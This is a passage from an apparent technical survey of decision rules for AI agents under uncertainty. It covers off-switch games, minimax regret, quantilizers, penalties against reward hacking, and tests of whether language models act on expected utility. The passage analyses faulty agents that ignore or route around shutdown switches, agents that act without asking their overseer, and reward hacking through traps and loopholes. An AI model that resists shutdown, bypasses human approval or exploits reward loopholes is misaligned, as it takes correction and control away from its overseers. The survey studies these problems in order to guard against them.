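The paper also covers people who can't compare some options, because the options are too similar or the person has several conflicting aims. With several aims, each option has a list of utilities, and one option is clearly better than another only if it dominates the other, for example by being better on some aims and worse on none. If the agent is uncertain and the person is rational, neither acting nor doing nothing dominates deferring. This result is weaker than the original theorem because it doesn't show that deferring is best. The agent may be unable to rank deferring against acting, in which case it needs a further rule to decide. Benavoli and colleagues expect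 that agents with several utilities to estimate will be more uncertain and defer more often.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with an agent that learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three agents that kept a probability distribution, exact or approximate, deferred in some cases and differed little from one another. The researchers conclude that developers should not build such systems on models that give no measure of uncertainty. The single-estimate result follows from the theory, since an agent that thinks it knows the answer has nothing to gain from deferring to a fallible judge. The simulations also show that a rough approximation of the uncertainty can be good enough. However, the true utilities came from the same broad family that the agents assumed, and the theory supposes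 that both players know the agent's prior, which the researchers say is unlikely to hold in real applications.

### When the right answer is not among the candidates

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the agent's prior is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In the theorem that deferring is never worse, "worse" is judged by the agent's own beliefs. If a programming error has corrupted those beliefs, the agent may see no reason to obey an order to shut down, however uncertain it is about other things.

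In Carey's example, a number $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A risky action yields $2-52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action yields 1. A correctly programmed agent listens to the person because her recommendation is evidence about $\theta$. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent calculates the risky action's value as $2+52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54 and always more than 1. The faulty agent is as uncertain about $\theta$ as the correct one, but no value of $\theta$ would make it follow a recommendation to take the safe action.

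In 5 percent of cases, the agent is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the person loses 50. This lowers her expected utility by 2.5. The other 95 percent of cases can add at most 1.9, so her expected utility is negative whatever she does. An off switch that the agent can ignore doesn't change this, because the faulty agent ignores it.

Hard-coding the agent to shut down when told to does help. The person can recommend the safe action, then order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky path anyway. This is worth 1 when the agent works properly and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But if a faulty agent can find a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route and the expected utility is negative again. Carey considers two repairs:

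- A large reward for shutting down makes a correctly programmed agent shut down too, so it is useless.
- Compensating the agent for whatever it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch costs the agent a little, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

This example shows that uncertainty protects against an error only if the agent considers the truth possible. Its probabilities and payoffs are invented, so it doesn't show how often such errors would happen. Better evidence could have corrected the overconfident agent above, which gave the truth too little weight, but more evidence about $\theta$ would not correct the sign error. An agent could check whether its model predicts the person's orders at all, but Carey replies that any such check covers only some kinds of error. He argues that designers can't make an agent uncertain about everything that might matter,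 because the calculation is intractable. He prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code to one that depends on the whole prior being right.

### When neither side knows everything

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption and shows that, even when the person is perfectly rational and the agent shares her utility function, they can do better if the agent sometimes acts without deferring to her.

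In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code it has obtained is in a legacy or a modern format. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
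| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits for permission. On version 1.0, running code of an unknown type is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses, which is worth 0. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average over both versions is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

The agent and the human do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits for her decision only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 3 or −1, and she permits modern code only on version 2.0, where it yields 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, the best they can achieve. An agent that maximises the shared utility will therefore bypass her half the time, even though it is certain of her utility function and she makes no mistakes with the information she has.

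Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the agent's observations add nothing to what the person knows. If instead the person's observations add nothing to what the agent knows, the agent never needs to defer. Between these extremes, they found games in which giving the person more information, or the agent less, makes the agent defer less in optimal play, which is the reverse of what one might expect.

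Complete communication solves the problem. If the agent could tell the person which code it had, it could leave every decision to her, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Limited communication never lowers the best achievable utility, but it can make the agent defer less often. A designer who wants an agent that always accepts shutdown may therefore have to give up some expected utility. In the file example without communication, the loss is 0.75.

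## Decision rules that limit the damage

An agent that is unsure of its utility function can average over the candidates, but the average will sometimes favour a gamble that would be very bad under one of them. Suppose the software agent with the duplicate folder thinks a deletion has a 0.8 chance of being correct, but doesn't know whether a wrong deletion does damage $D=1$ or $D=20$. Deleting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 in the first case and 0.8 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2 in the second, while asking the owner is worth 0 in both. If the agent gives $D=1$ a probability of 90 percent, deleting averages 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.22, so it deletes.

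Two more cautious rules do not use the probabilities of the candidate utility functions. With the worst-case rule, also called maximin, the agent picks the action whose lowest value under any candidate is highest. An action's regret under a candidate is how much less it is worth than the best action under that candidate. With minimax regret, the agent picks the action whose highest regret is lowest.

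| | Value if $D=1$ | Value if $D=20$ | Lowest value | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.6 | −3.2 | −3.2 | 3.2 |
| Ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Under either rule the agent asks. An averaging agent would ask too if it gave $D=1$ a probability below 84 percent.

Maximin and minimax regret can disagree. If the second candidate is $D=5$, deleting is worth −0.2 under it. A maximin agent still asks, to avoid a possible loss of 0.2. A minimax-regret agent deletes, because its maximum regret is 0.2 for deleting and 0.6 for asking.

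Maximin also has an odd dependence on where each candidate's zero lies. In the original example, subtracting 10 from every utility under $D=1$ changes none of that candidate's preferences, but the lowest value becomes −9.4 for deleting and −10 for asking, so the maximin agent deletes. Regret avoids this problem because it is a difference between two utilities under the same candidate, so the 10 cancels. But regret has an odd dependence on which other actions are available. In the example with $D=5$, suppose the agent could also archive the folder, with utility −2 under the first candidate and 1 under the second. The agent won't archive it, since the highest regret of doing so is 2.6. But the new option raises the highest regret of deleting to 1.2 and that of asking to 1, so the agent now asks instead of deleting.

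Both rules need a candidate set that includes the truth and few implausible extremes. If the candidates are $D=1$ and $D=5$ but the true damage is 100, the minimax-regret agent deletes the folder and gets 0.8 − 20 = −19.2 on average. If the designer adds $D=10{,}000$ to be safe, the agent asks whenever its chance of being right is below 99.98 percent.

### Minimax regret over long plans

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2009, apply minimax regret to agents that collect rewards over many steps. The designer supplies a set $\mathcal R$ of possible reward functions, for example by giving an upper and a lower limit for each reward. If $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$, the agent picks the policy that minimises

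$$\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Bigl[\max_{\pi'}V_r(\pi')-V_r(\pi)\Bigr].$$

If the smallest achievable highest regret is $\delta$, no other policy can do more than $\delta$ better than the policy that achieves it, whichever reward function in the set is true. That policy may randomize between actions. In the folder example with $D=1$ or 20, deleting 16 percent of the time lowers the highest regret from 0.6 to 0.51.

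This policy is hard to compute. A maximin planner can work backwards one step at a time and assume the worst at each step. For regret, that would let an imagined adversary use a different reward function at every step, which would exaggerate the regret. The algorithm therefore has to keep one reward function for the whole plan, and it alternates between two calculations:

1. Find the policy with the lowest regret against a short list of reward functions. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.
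2. Find the reward function in $\mathcal R$ that gives this policy the most regret. If the regret is higher than under every function on the list, add the new function and go back to the first calculation. Otherwise stop.

In practice the list stays short, but the second calculation can be slow because it has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, which makes 5,000 variables for 1,000 states and five actions. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Treating the variables as continuous makes the search much easier, but it can underestimate the regret, and the procedure may then fail to converge.

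Later work reduced the computation needed in some cases. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) consider only policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in the set, and find that a small selection of them gives close approximations much faster. There are usually too many of these policies to use them all, so in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier add and remove policies as they learn more about the rewards. The method in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) works step by step. It covers uncertain costs and transition probabilities, and is exact if the uncertainties are independent of one another.

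The regret calculation also helps a designer decide what to ask. Regan and Boutilier use questions of the form "Is this reward at least $b$?", which a person can answer by comparing a sure outcome with a gamble. In the folder example, suppose $D$ could be anything from 1 to 20. At a 0.8 chance of success, deleting breaks even at $D=4$, so the agent should ask whether $D$ is at least 4. If it is, the agent should ask the owner about the folder; otherwise it should delete. Either answer brings the agent's regret to zero without revealing the exact value of $D$. The 2012 paper likewise reports near-optimal policies from very imprecise rewards.

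The answers have to be about reward, though, and people may rate a state highly because of what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues studied this confusion of means and ends. Regan and Boutilier recognise the problem but don't model it. If people confuse the two, their answers can exclude the true reward function from the set, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Quantilizers

Minimax regret protects only against utility functions in the candidate set. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, needs no such set. It needs a base policy, such as the choices of a competent employee, and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. It then works as follows:

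1. Rank the base policy's actions by proxy utility, highest first.
2. Go down the ranking until the actions so far have a total probability of $q$ under the base policy.
3. Draw one of these actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy.

With $q=1$ the agent imitates the base policy, and as $q$ shrinks it gets closer to always taking the highest-ranked action. A program can approximate a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ by drawing 1,000 actions from the base policy and picking one at random from the 100 with the highest proxy utility.

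The quantilizer's guarantee has a short proof. Let $P(a)$ be the probability of an action under the base policy and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Actions in the top fraction have $Q(a)=P(a)/q$, except that the last one may have less if only part of its probability fits. All other actions have $Q(a)=0$. So $Q(a)\le P(a)/q$ for every action. Now let $h(a)$ be the harm an action does, where $h$ is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $h(a)$ and adding up gives

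$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,h(a).$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. This bound holds for every non-negative harm function, so nobody has to know which one is right. With $q=0.1$, a harm that the base policy causes once in a million decisions happens at most once in 100,000.

The designer has to choose between a higher proxy utility and a stronger guarantee. If proxy utilities under the base policy are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the choice looks like this:

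| Fraction $q$ | Average proxy utility | Expected harm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | the base policy's |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times the base policy's |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher average proxy utility than the quantilizer. Any single action might be the only harmful one, so a rule with this guarantee can never make an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base policy. The quantilizer gives this full increase to the highest-ranked actions. Best-of-$N$ sampling from the base policy has a similar guarantee, with $N$ in place of $1/q$, because an action has to be among the $N$ draws to be chosen. The best of ten draws averages 1.54, a little less than the quantilizer's 1.75 with the same limit on harm.

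The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If the base policy causes a harm once in 100 decisions, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ may cause it as often as once in 10. The base policy also has to take good actions sometimes, since the quantilizer can't take an action that the base policy never would.

Harm can also accumulate over many decisions. An agent that causes an average of one accident per 100,000 decisions has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one over that many decisions, compared with about 10 percent under the base policy. The increase is larger if a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it takes three, and the base policy takes each with probability 0.01, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step with $q=0.1$ can take each with probability 0.1, which makes the disaster a thousand times as likely.

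Ranking complete plans instead of single steps brings the limit back to $1/q$, but the agent can improve much less on the base policy at each step. If a total factor of 10 is spread evenly over a ten-step plan, each step is allowed a factor of only 1.26, which means choosing from the top 79 percent of actions each time.

### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Developers of language models more often use the KL penalty, under which the agent maximises

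$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer to the base policy $\pi_0$. We can rewrite this as a constant minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, with

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{\hat U(x)/\beta}}{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat U(y)/\beta}}.$$

KL is never negative and is 0 only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. $\pi^*$ multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\hat U/\beta}$ and then rescales them to add up to 1.

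The protection therefore depends on how far the proxy overrates an action. Suppose the base policy uses a harmful loophole with probability one in a million, and the proxy gives every other action a utility of 0. With $\beta=1$, the probability of the loophole rises as follows.

| Proxy utility of the loophole | Probability with KL penalty | Highest probability for a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
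| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.00001 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.00001 |

A quantilizer would also rule out the policy that defeated the KL penalty under heavy-tailed error. That policy raised a probability from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$, but with $q=0.1$ the probability could rise only to $10^{-17}$. The designer also has to choose $\beta$. The theorem shows that some limited amount of optimisation beats the baseline, but it doesn't identify the right amount.

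A penalty on actions has another weakness in long tasks, where one unusual action can change everything that follows. Suppose that at the start of each run, the base policy goes through a door 1 percent of the time and then stays on the other side. A new policy goes through half the time and otherwise acts exactly like the base policy. Its KL penalty is about 1.6 nats at the door and zero afterwards, even if the new policy then collects a high proxy reward for thousands of steps.

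A penalty on state visits addresses this. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ the same for the base policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1.$$

It is 0 for the base policy. The agent that goes through the door half the time has a $\chi^2$ of about 24.

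*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, connects this penalty to the quality of the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) describe the method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which builds on it. A proxy is $r$-correlated with the true reward if the two have a correlation of $r>0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. To avoid ending up with less true reward than the base policy, the agent maximises

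$$\text{average proxy reward}-\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. With a perfect correlation the penalty disappears, and the lower the correlation, the closer the agent stays to the base policy. The method's name is occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

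In the April 2026 successor, Liu and colleagues consider every reward function that has the stated correlation with the proxy and maximise the agent's average reward under the worst of them. The worst case has a formula, so this may not be much harder than adding a penalty.

Rescale the proxy reward $P$ and the true reward $T$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Then

$$T=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W,$$

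where $W$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$. The agent knows nothing else about $W$. Let $p$ be the new policy's average proxy reward and $L=\mu_\pi/\mu_0$ the factor by which it visits each state and action more often than the base policy. The new policy's average of $W$ equals the base policy's average of $LW$. That in turn equals the base policy's average of $(L-1-pP)W$, because $W$ has mean 0 and no correlation with $P$. The average square of $L-1-pP$ is $\chi^2-p^2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the new policy's average of $W$ is at least $-\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$. Its average true reward is therefore at least

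$$rp-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}.$$

The base policy's average is 0, so this is also a lower limit on the improvement.

Suppose the drone's base policy divides its time equally among four districts. Two have a rescaled proxy reward of 1 and two of −1, and $r=0.4$. One new policy divides its time equally between the two good districts, and another spends all its time in one of them. Both have an average proxy reward of 1. For the first, $\chi^2$ is 1 and the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.4. For the second, $\chi^2$ is 3 and the lower bound is 0.4 − 0.917 × 1.414 = −0.9, since the true reward could be −0.9 in the chosen district and 1.7 in the other good one. The first policy would still average 0.4 in that case because it visits both. ORPO's penalty is larger than necessary for the first policy, because it uses $\chi^2$ without subtracting $p^2$.

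To apply the formula, Liu and colleagues train a second network to estimate $L$. They tested the method in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy rewards vehicle speed instead of short commutes.
- In pandemic policy, the proxy leaves out political costs.
- In glucose monitoring, the proxy is the expected cost of treating the patient rather than a measure of health risk.
- In a tomato-watering grid, a sprinkler gives a bonus that is not part of the true reward.
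- In language-model training, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion stands in for the truth.

The table gives results relative to the base policy, which scores 0.

| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, worst-case training | Worst-case reward, ORPO | Worst-case reward, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
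| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method has a better worst-case score in every environment, and unlike ORPO's, its true reward never falls below the base policy's. But its true reward is lower than ORPO's in three of the five environments. Part of the gain comes from estimating $L$ better. When the researchers gave ORPO the same estimates, its true reward in the pandemic environment rose from −1.0 to 1.2, almost as high as the new method's, and its worst-case score in the tomato grid became the best of the three.

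All the worst-case scores are negative, while an agent that follows the base policy scores 0. Each of these policies is therefore worse than the base policy by the criterion it was trained on, and the formula does not guarantee that any of them will bring an improvement. Training reduced the possible loss compared with ORPO, but the worst-case scores remained far from the best achievable.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between vehicles, with no negative weights. This rules out many strange reward functions. Its worst-case scores within this smaller set were positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. They fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the researchers computed them with the features of the true reward, some of which were missing in training. The worst-case weights can still help a designer find weak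 points in the proxy.

The guarantee also requires the agent to avoid every state that the base policy never visits, because a correlation measured under the base policy puts no limit on the true reward in those states. The worst-case scores above leave them out. In the traffic and tomato environments, where the networks or samples detected visits to such states, the new method visited them less often than ORPO.

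The designer also has to set the correlation $r$ to about the right value, usually without knowing what that is. Liu and colleagues trained agents with nine values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The trained policy earned more true reward than the base policy for only two of the nine values in the traffic environment, three in the pandemic environment and five in the tomato grid. In the tomato grid, where the base policy earns 5.96 on the original scale, the agent earned 8.24 with $r=0.4$ but only 0.16 with $r=0.7$.

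The researchers say they chose the $r$ with the best worst-case score, a method that doesn't require knowing the true reward. The published tomato results don't quite fit this, since $r=0.2$ scored −0.72 and the chosen 0.4 scored −1.37. However, the agent with 0.4 spent much less time in unfamiliar states. It would be safer to estimate $r$ from a sample of states for which people can provide the true reward, which the paper also suggests.

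### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another method from April 2026 reduces an action's score if there is disagreement about its value. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five separate estimators of each action's value and collects reward ratings from three simulated annotators. If $\mu$ is the average estimate, $\sigma_m$ the standard deviation among the estimators and $\sigma_h$ that among the annotators, the action's score with the paper's usual settings is

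$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}.$$

An action worth 4 with a total disagreement of 1.5 scores 1.6, and an action worth 3 with a total disagreement of 0.2 scores 2.5, so the agent prefers the second. This differs from risk aversion over money because the agent discounts for doubt about the value itself, not for chance in the outcome.

The formula works badly for negative values because disagreement raises their scores. An action worth −10 with a disagreement of 4 scores −2, so the agent prefers it to an action certainly worth −3. Adding a constant to all the values can therefore change the choice, which should never happen with utilities. The paper proves that a related learning rule converges, but the proof assumes fixed discounts that apply only to immediate rewards. In the score above, the discount applies to the whole estimated value and changes as the estimators learn.

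The main test is a grid on which reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each step subtracts 0.1, and trap squares give 4 in proxy reward. On a six-by-six grid, an ordinary Q-learning agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode by the end of training, while the discounting agent almost never did. An agent that measured disagreement without using it did little better than the ordinary one, with 13.5 visits. Discounting only for disagreement among estimators left 4 visits, and discounting only for disagreement among annotators left 9.

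On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, the discounting agent made 274 trap visits over the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for DQN, a reduction of 93.6 percent. Three more conservative learning methods did no better than DQN. However, another table in the paper lists only 10 visits for the discounting agent on the same grid over the same number of episodes.

The agent may also have stopped doing its task. On the large grid, its average observed reward was 1.2. The paper attributes this to the agent avoiding the traps, but walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8, so the agent probably rarely reached it. The results for the small grid are contradictory. The agent's true return of −4.0 is exactly what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal, but its observed return of 9.1 is about what it would get by walking directly there. The paper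 reports the gap between them as 3.2, although the two returns differ by 13.1.

Singha also tested the method on simulated walking robots. In one test, agents trained by standard methods reached returns of about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110. A separate policy trained to walk without jerky movements averaged 108. Singha takes this as the return for walking without exploiting the simulator, which would mean the higher-scoring agents were exploiting it, but we can't tell from the returns alone whether they were or had learned to walk better. Training with the method also takes two to three times as much computation, and discounting too strongly made agents explore less and earn lower returns.

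The method depends on people and estimators disagreeing most where the proxy is most wrong. Singha states this as an assumption, and the experiment was set up to satisfy it, with one annotator's ratings having a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere. The method does not discount errors that everyone shares. For example, if all the drone's raters are customers who want hot pizza, they will agree that the ridge route is excellent, and the drone will keep flying over the hospital.

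## How far language-model agents act on expected utility

The decision rules above assume an agent that weights each outcome's utility by its probability. Researchers have begun to test whether language models choose this way, but they can observe only the choices. Suppose an agent deletes the duplicate folder instead of asking the owner. If it thinks the deletion is 95 percent likely to be correct, its choice is consistent with any damage $D$ below 19. If it thinks the deletion is 60 percent likely to be correct, $D$ must be below 1.5. Someone who sees only the deletion can't tell whether the agent is confident and takes mistakes seriously, or is unsure and hardly minds them.

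Observing more of an agent's choices helps less than one might expect in recovering its beliefs and utilities. Helzner (2026, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*) simulated agents with known beliefs and utilities and tried to recover both from their choices. He could estimate how reliably an agent chose the best option by its own standards, but its beliefs and utilities remained very uncertain because different combinations of them could explain the same choices. Replacing 25 of 50 choices by gambles with known odds narrowed the estimates of the utilities by less than 1 percent, even though such gambles leave only the utilities to estimate.

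Most studies either state the probabilities in the question and assume that the model accepts them, or ask for the model's own probabilities and assume that it acts on them. Even if the assumption holds and a utility function fits the model's choices perfectly, this shows only that the function describes those choices. The model may not calculate expected utilities at all, just as a lookup table can play perfect tic-tac-toe without calculating them. The function may also differ from the one the developers intended.

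### Fitting a utility curve to choices

Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so no utility function can match every answer. Economists deal with similar noise in human choices by using a random-utility model, in which an agent is more likely to choose the better option but doesn't always do so. A common version gives the probability of choosing a risky option $R$ over a safe option $S$ as

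$$\Pr(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(EU(R)-EU(S))}}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the choice is random. As $\beta$ grows, the agent almost always takes the option with the higher expected utility.

Suppose a model can choose between \$40 for certain and an even chance of \$100, and it takes the \$40 in 80 percent of runs. If utility is linear in dollars, the gamble is worth 50, so the formula predicts that the model will usually gamble for any positive $\beta$. If utility is the square root of dollars, the gamble is worth 5 and the certain sum 6.32, and a $\beta$ of about 1.05 gives the observed 80 percent. A fitting program searches for the utility curve and $\beta$ that make the model's answers most probable across many choices. Researchers then check how well the curve predicts choices left out of the fit.

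In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted a wide range of utility functions to the choices of six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also gave the models a 13-question risk-tolerance test from personal finance, using neutral, aggressive and cautious prompts. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

| Model | Score, neutral | Score, aggressive | Score, cautious | Choices the best curve predicts |
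|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

The best-fitting utility curve for the DeepSeek model predicts its choices about as well as a coin toss, so it is little help in understanding the model. The curves fit best for the two Instruct models, which had extra training to follow instructions. The questionnaire rates all six models "average" with the neutral prompt, so it doesn't show how much they differ in consistency. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting a fitted utility function before checking that it predicts the model's choices.

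An average score also doesn't mean that a model is risk-neutral, because the scale compares it with people. One question offers a choice between \$1,000 for certain, a 50 percent chance of \$5,000, a 25 percent chance of \$10,000 and a 5 percent chance of \$100,000. The last option has the highest average payoff, at \$5,000, so a risk-neutral agent would choose it, but the test treats it as the riskiest answer.

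Helzner applied his own method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose among insurance claims to investigate and among gambles on urns, some with unclear odds. He collected about 300 choices in each task at each of five temperatures. (Higher temperatures make a model's output more random.) For GPT-4o on the urns, his equivalent of $\beta$ fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. For two gambles that differ by 0.02 in expected utility, this lowers the chance of picking the better one from 90 percent to 74 percent. He found no clear trend for Claude, but on the insurance task he could not have reliably detected even a decline as large as GPT-4o's from his data.

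Helzner stresses that these figures don't show how rational either model is. His statistical model can assign almost any pattern of beliefs to the 30 claims or gambles, so it measures how consistent the choices are with beliefs inferred from those same choices. An agent that avoids options just because their odds are unclear, which expected-utility theory doesn't allow, could therefore look like a maximiser with pessimistic beliefs.

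### Programming contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered GPT, Claude and Llama models a series of programming contracts that paid \$1 for correct code and cost \$1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Each of 512 runs had nine contracts, and the model saw the result of every contract it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that correctly predicted which tasks it could solve, and accepted only those, would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

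All the models were overconfident, and their average stated chance of success stayed above 50 percent even after repeated failures. Even so, by the fifth offer Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero.

Barkan and colleagues then looked for a threshold at each level of past profit, such that the model accepts a contract when its stated chance of success is above the threshold and declines when it is below. Such thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions, so the researchers conclude that the models decide roughly rationally given their own estimates. The thresholds also give a utility curve. At the threshold $p$, a model with profit $w$ is indifferent between accepting and declining, which means that

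$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\bigl(u(w)-u(w-1)\bigr).$$

Suppose the threshold is always 80 percent. Each extra dollar then adds a quarter as much utility as the one before. If profits of 0 and 1 have utilities of 0 and 1, a profit of 2 has utility 1.25 and a loss of 1 has utility −4. This is the CARA curve from the discussion of risk aversion, with an $\alpha$ of about 1.4 per dollar. All the models were risk-averse at every level of profit, and for most of them risk aversion was roughly constant except after larger losses.

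Any thresholds between 0 and 1 produce a utility curve that rises with profit, because the formula makes every step positive once one step is. The paper counts the rise in every fitted curve as evidence of rationality, but this part of the test could not have failed. A model that accepted every contract would also match a low threshold perfectly without using its estimates.

The apparent risk aversion may instead come from models correcting for their own overconfidence. If a model states an 80 percent chance of success on tasks it solves half the time, and its decisions allow for this, then an 80 percent threshold is exactly right for a risk-neutral agent. Claude Sonnet 3.5's behaviour fits this explanation, since its acceptance rate fell much further than its stated chances did. The stated chance may therefore differ from the estimate that guides the decision, but this is hard to detect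 in the experiment because the model gave its stated chance and its decision in the same reply.

The models' stated chances of success contain some information. On 1,140 single-step programming tasks, most models tended to give higher chances to tasks they could solve than to ones they couldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although the Claude models did improve. In another experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models estimated their chances after every step of 499 longer software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The four reasoning models did no better than the others.

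### Do stated beliefs guide decisions?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models in one conversation for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or to defer. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They used 200 cases for each problem, with five repetitions.

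The test does not require knowing the model's utility function. If the stated probability is the belief the model acts on, its decision should add no information about who is ill beyond that probability. Suppose a model outputs a 30 percent probability of illness for every patient in two groups, but diagnoses only the first group as ill. If illness is more common in the first group, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability leaves out.

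All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed this test, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15 percent for Llama. As the stated probability of illness rises, a model should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill, and the decisions usually moved in this direction. Nine combinations clearly did so, and only Llama on fever clearly did the opposite.

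The models' stated probabilities also contradicted one another. If half of all patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 30 percent risk and non-smokers a 20 percent risk, it should give a patient whose smoking status is unknown a 25 percent risk. On such checks, the models typically made much larger errors than a conventional statistical program. Models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on these checks.

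*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, used the same models and medical problems to estimate the penalties implied by the models' decisions. Suppose a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm. The model should then diagnose the patient as healthy if the probability of illness is below 12.5 percent, diagnose illness if it is above 50 percent, and defer in between. The study instead inferred the penalty ratios from the models' stated probabilities and decisions. The table gives the share of decisions that were optimal under different sets of penalties.

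| Model | Costs the model reports | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
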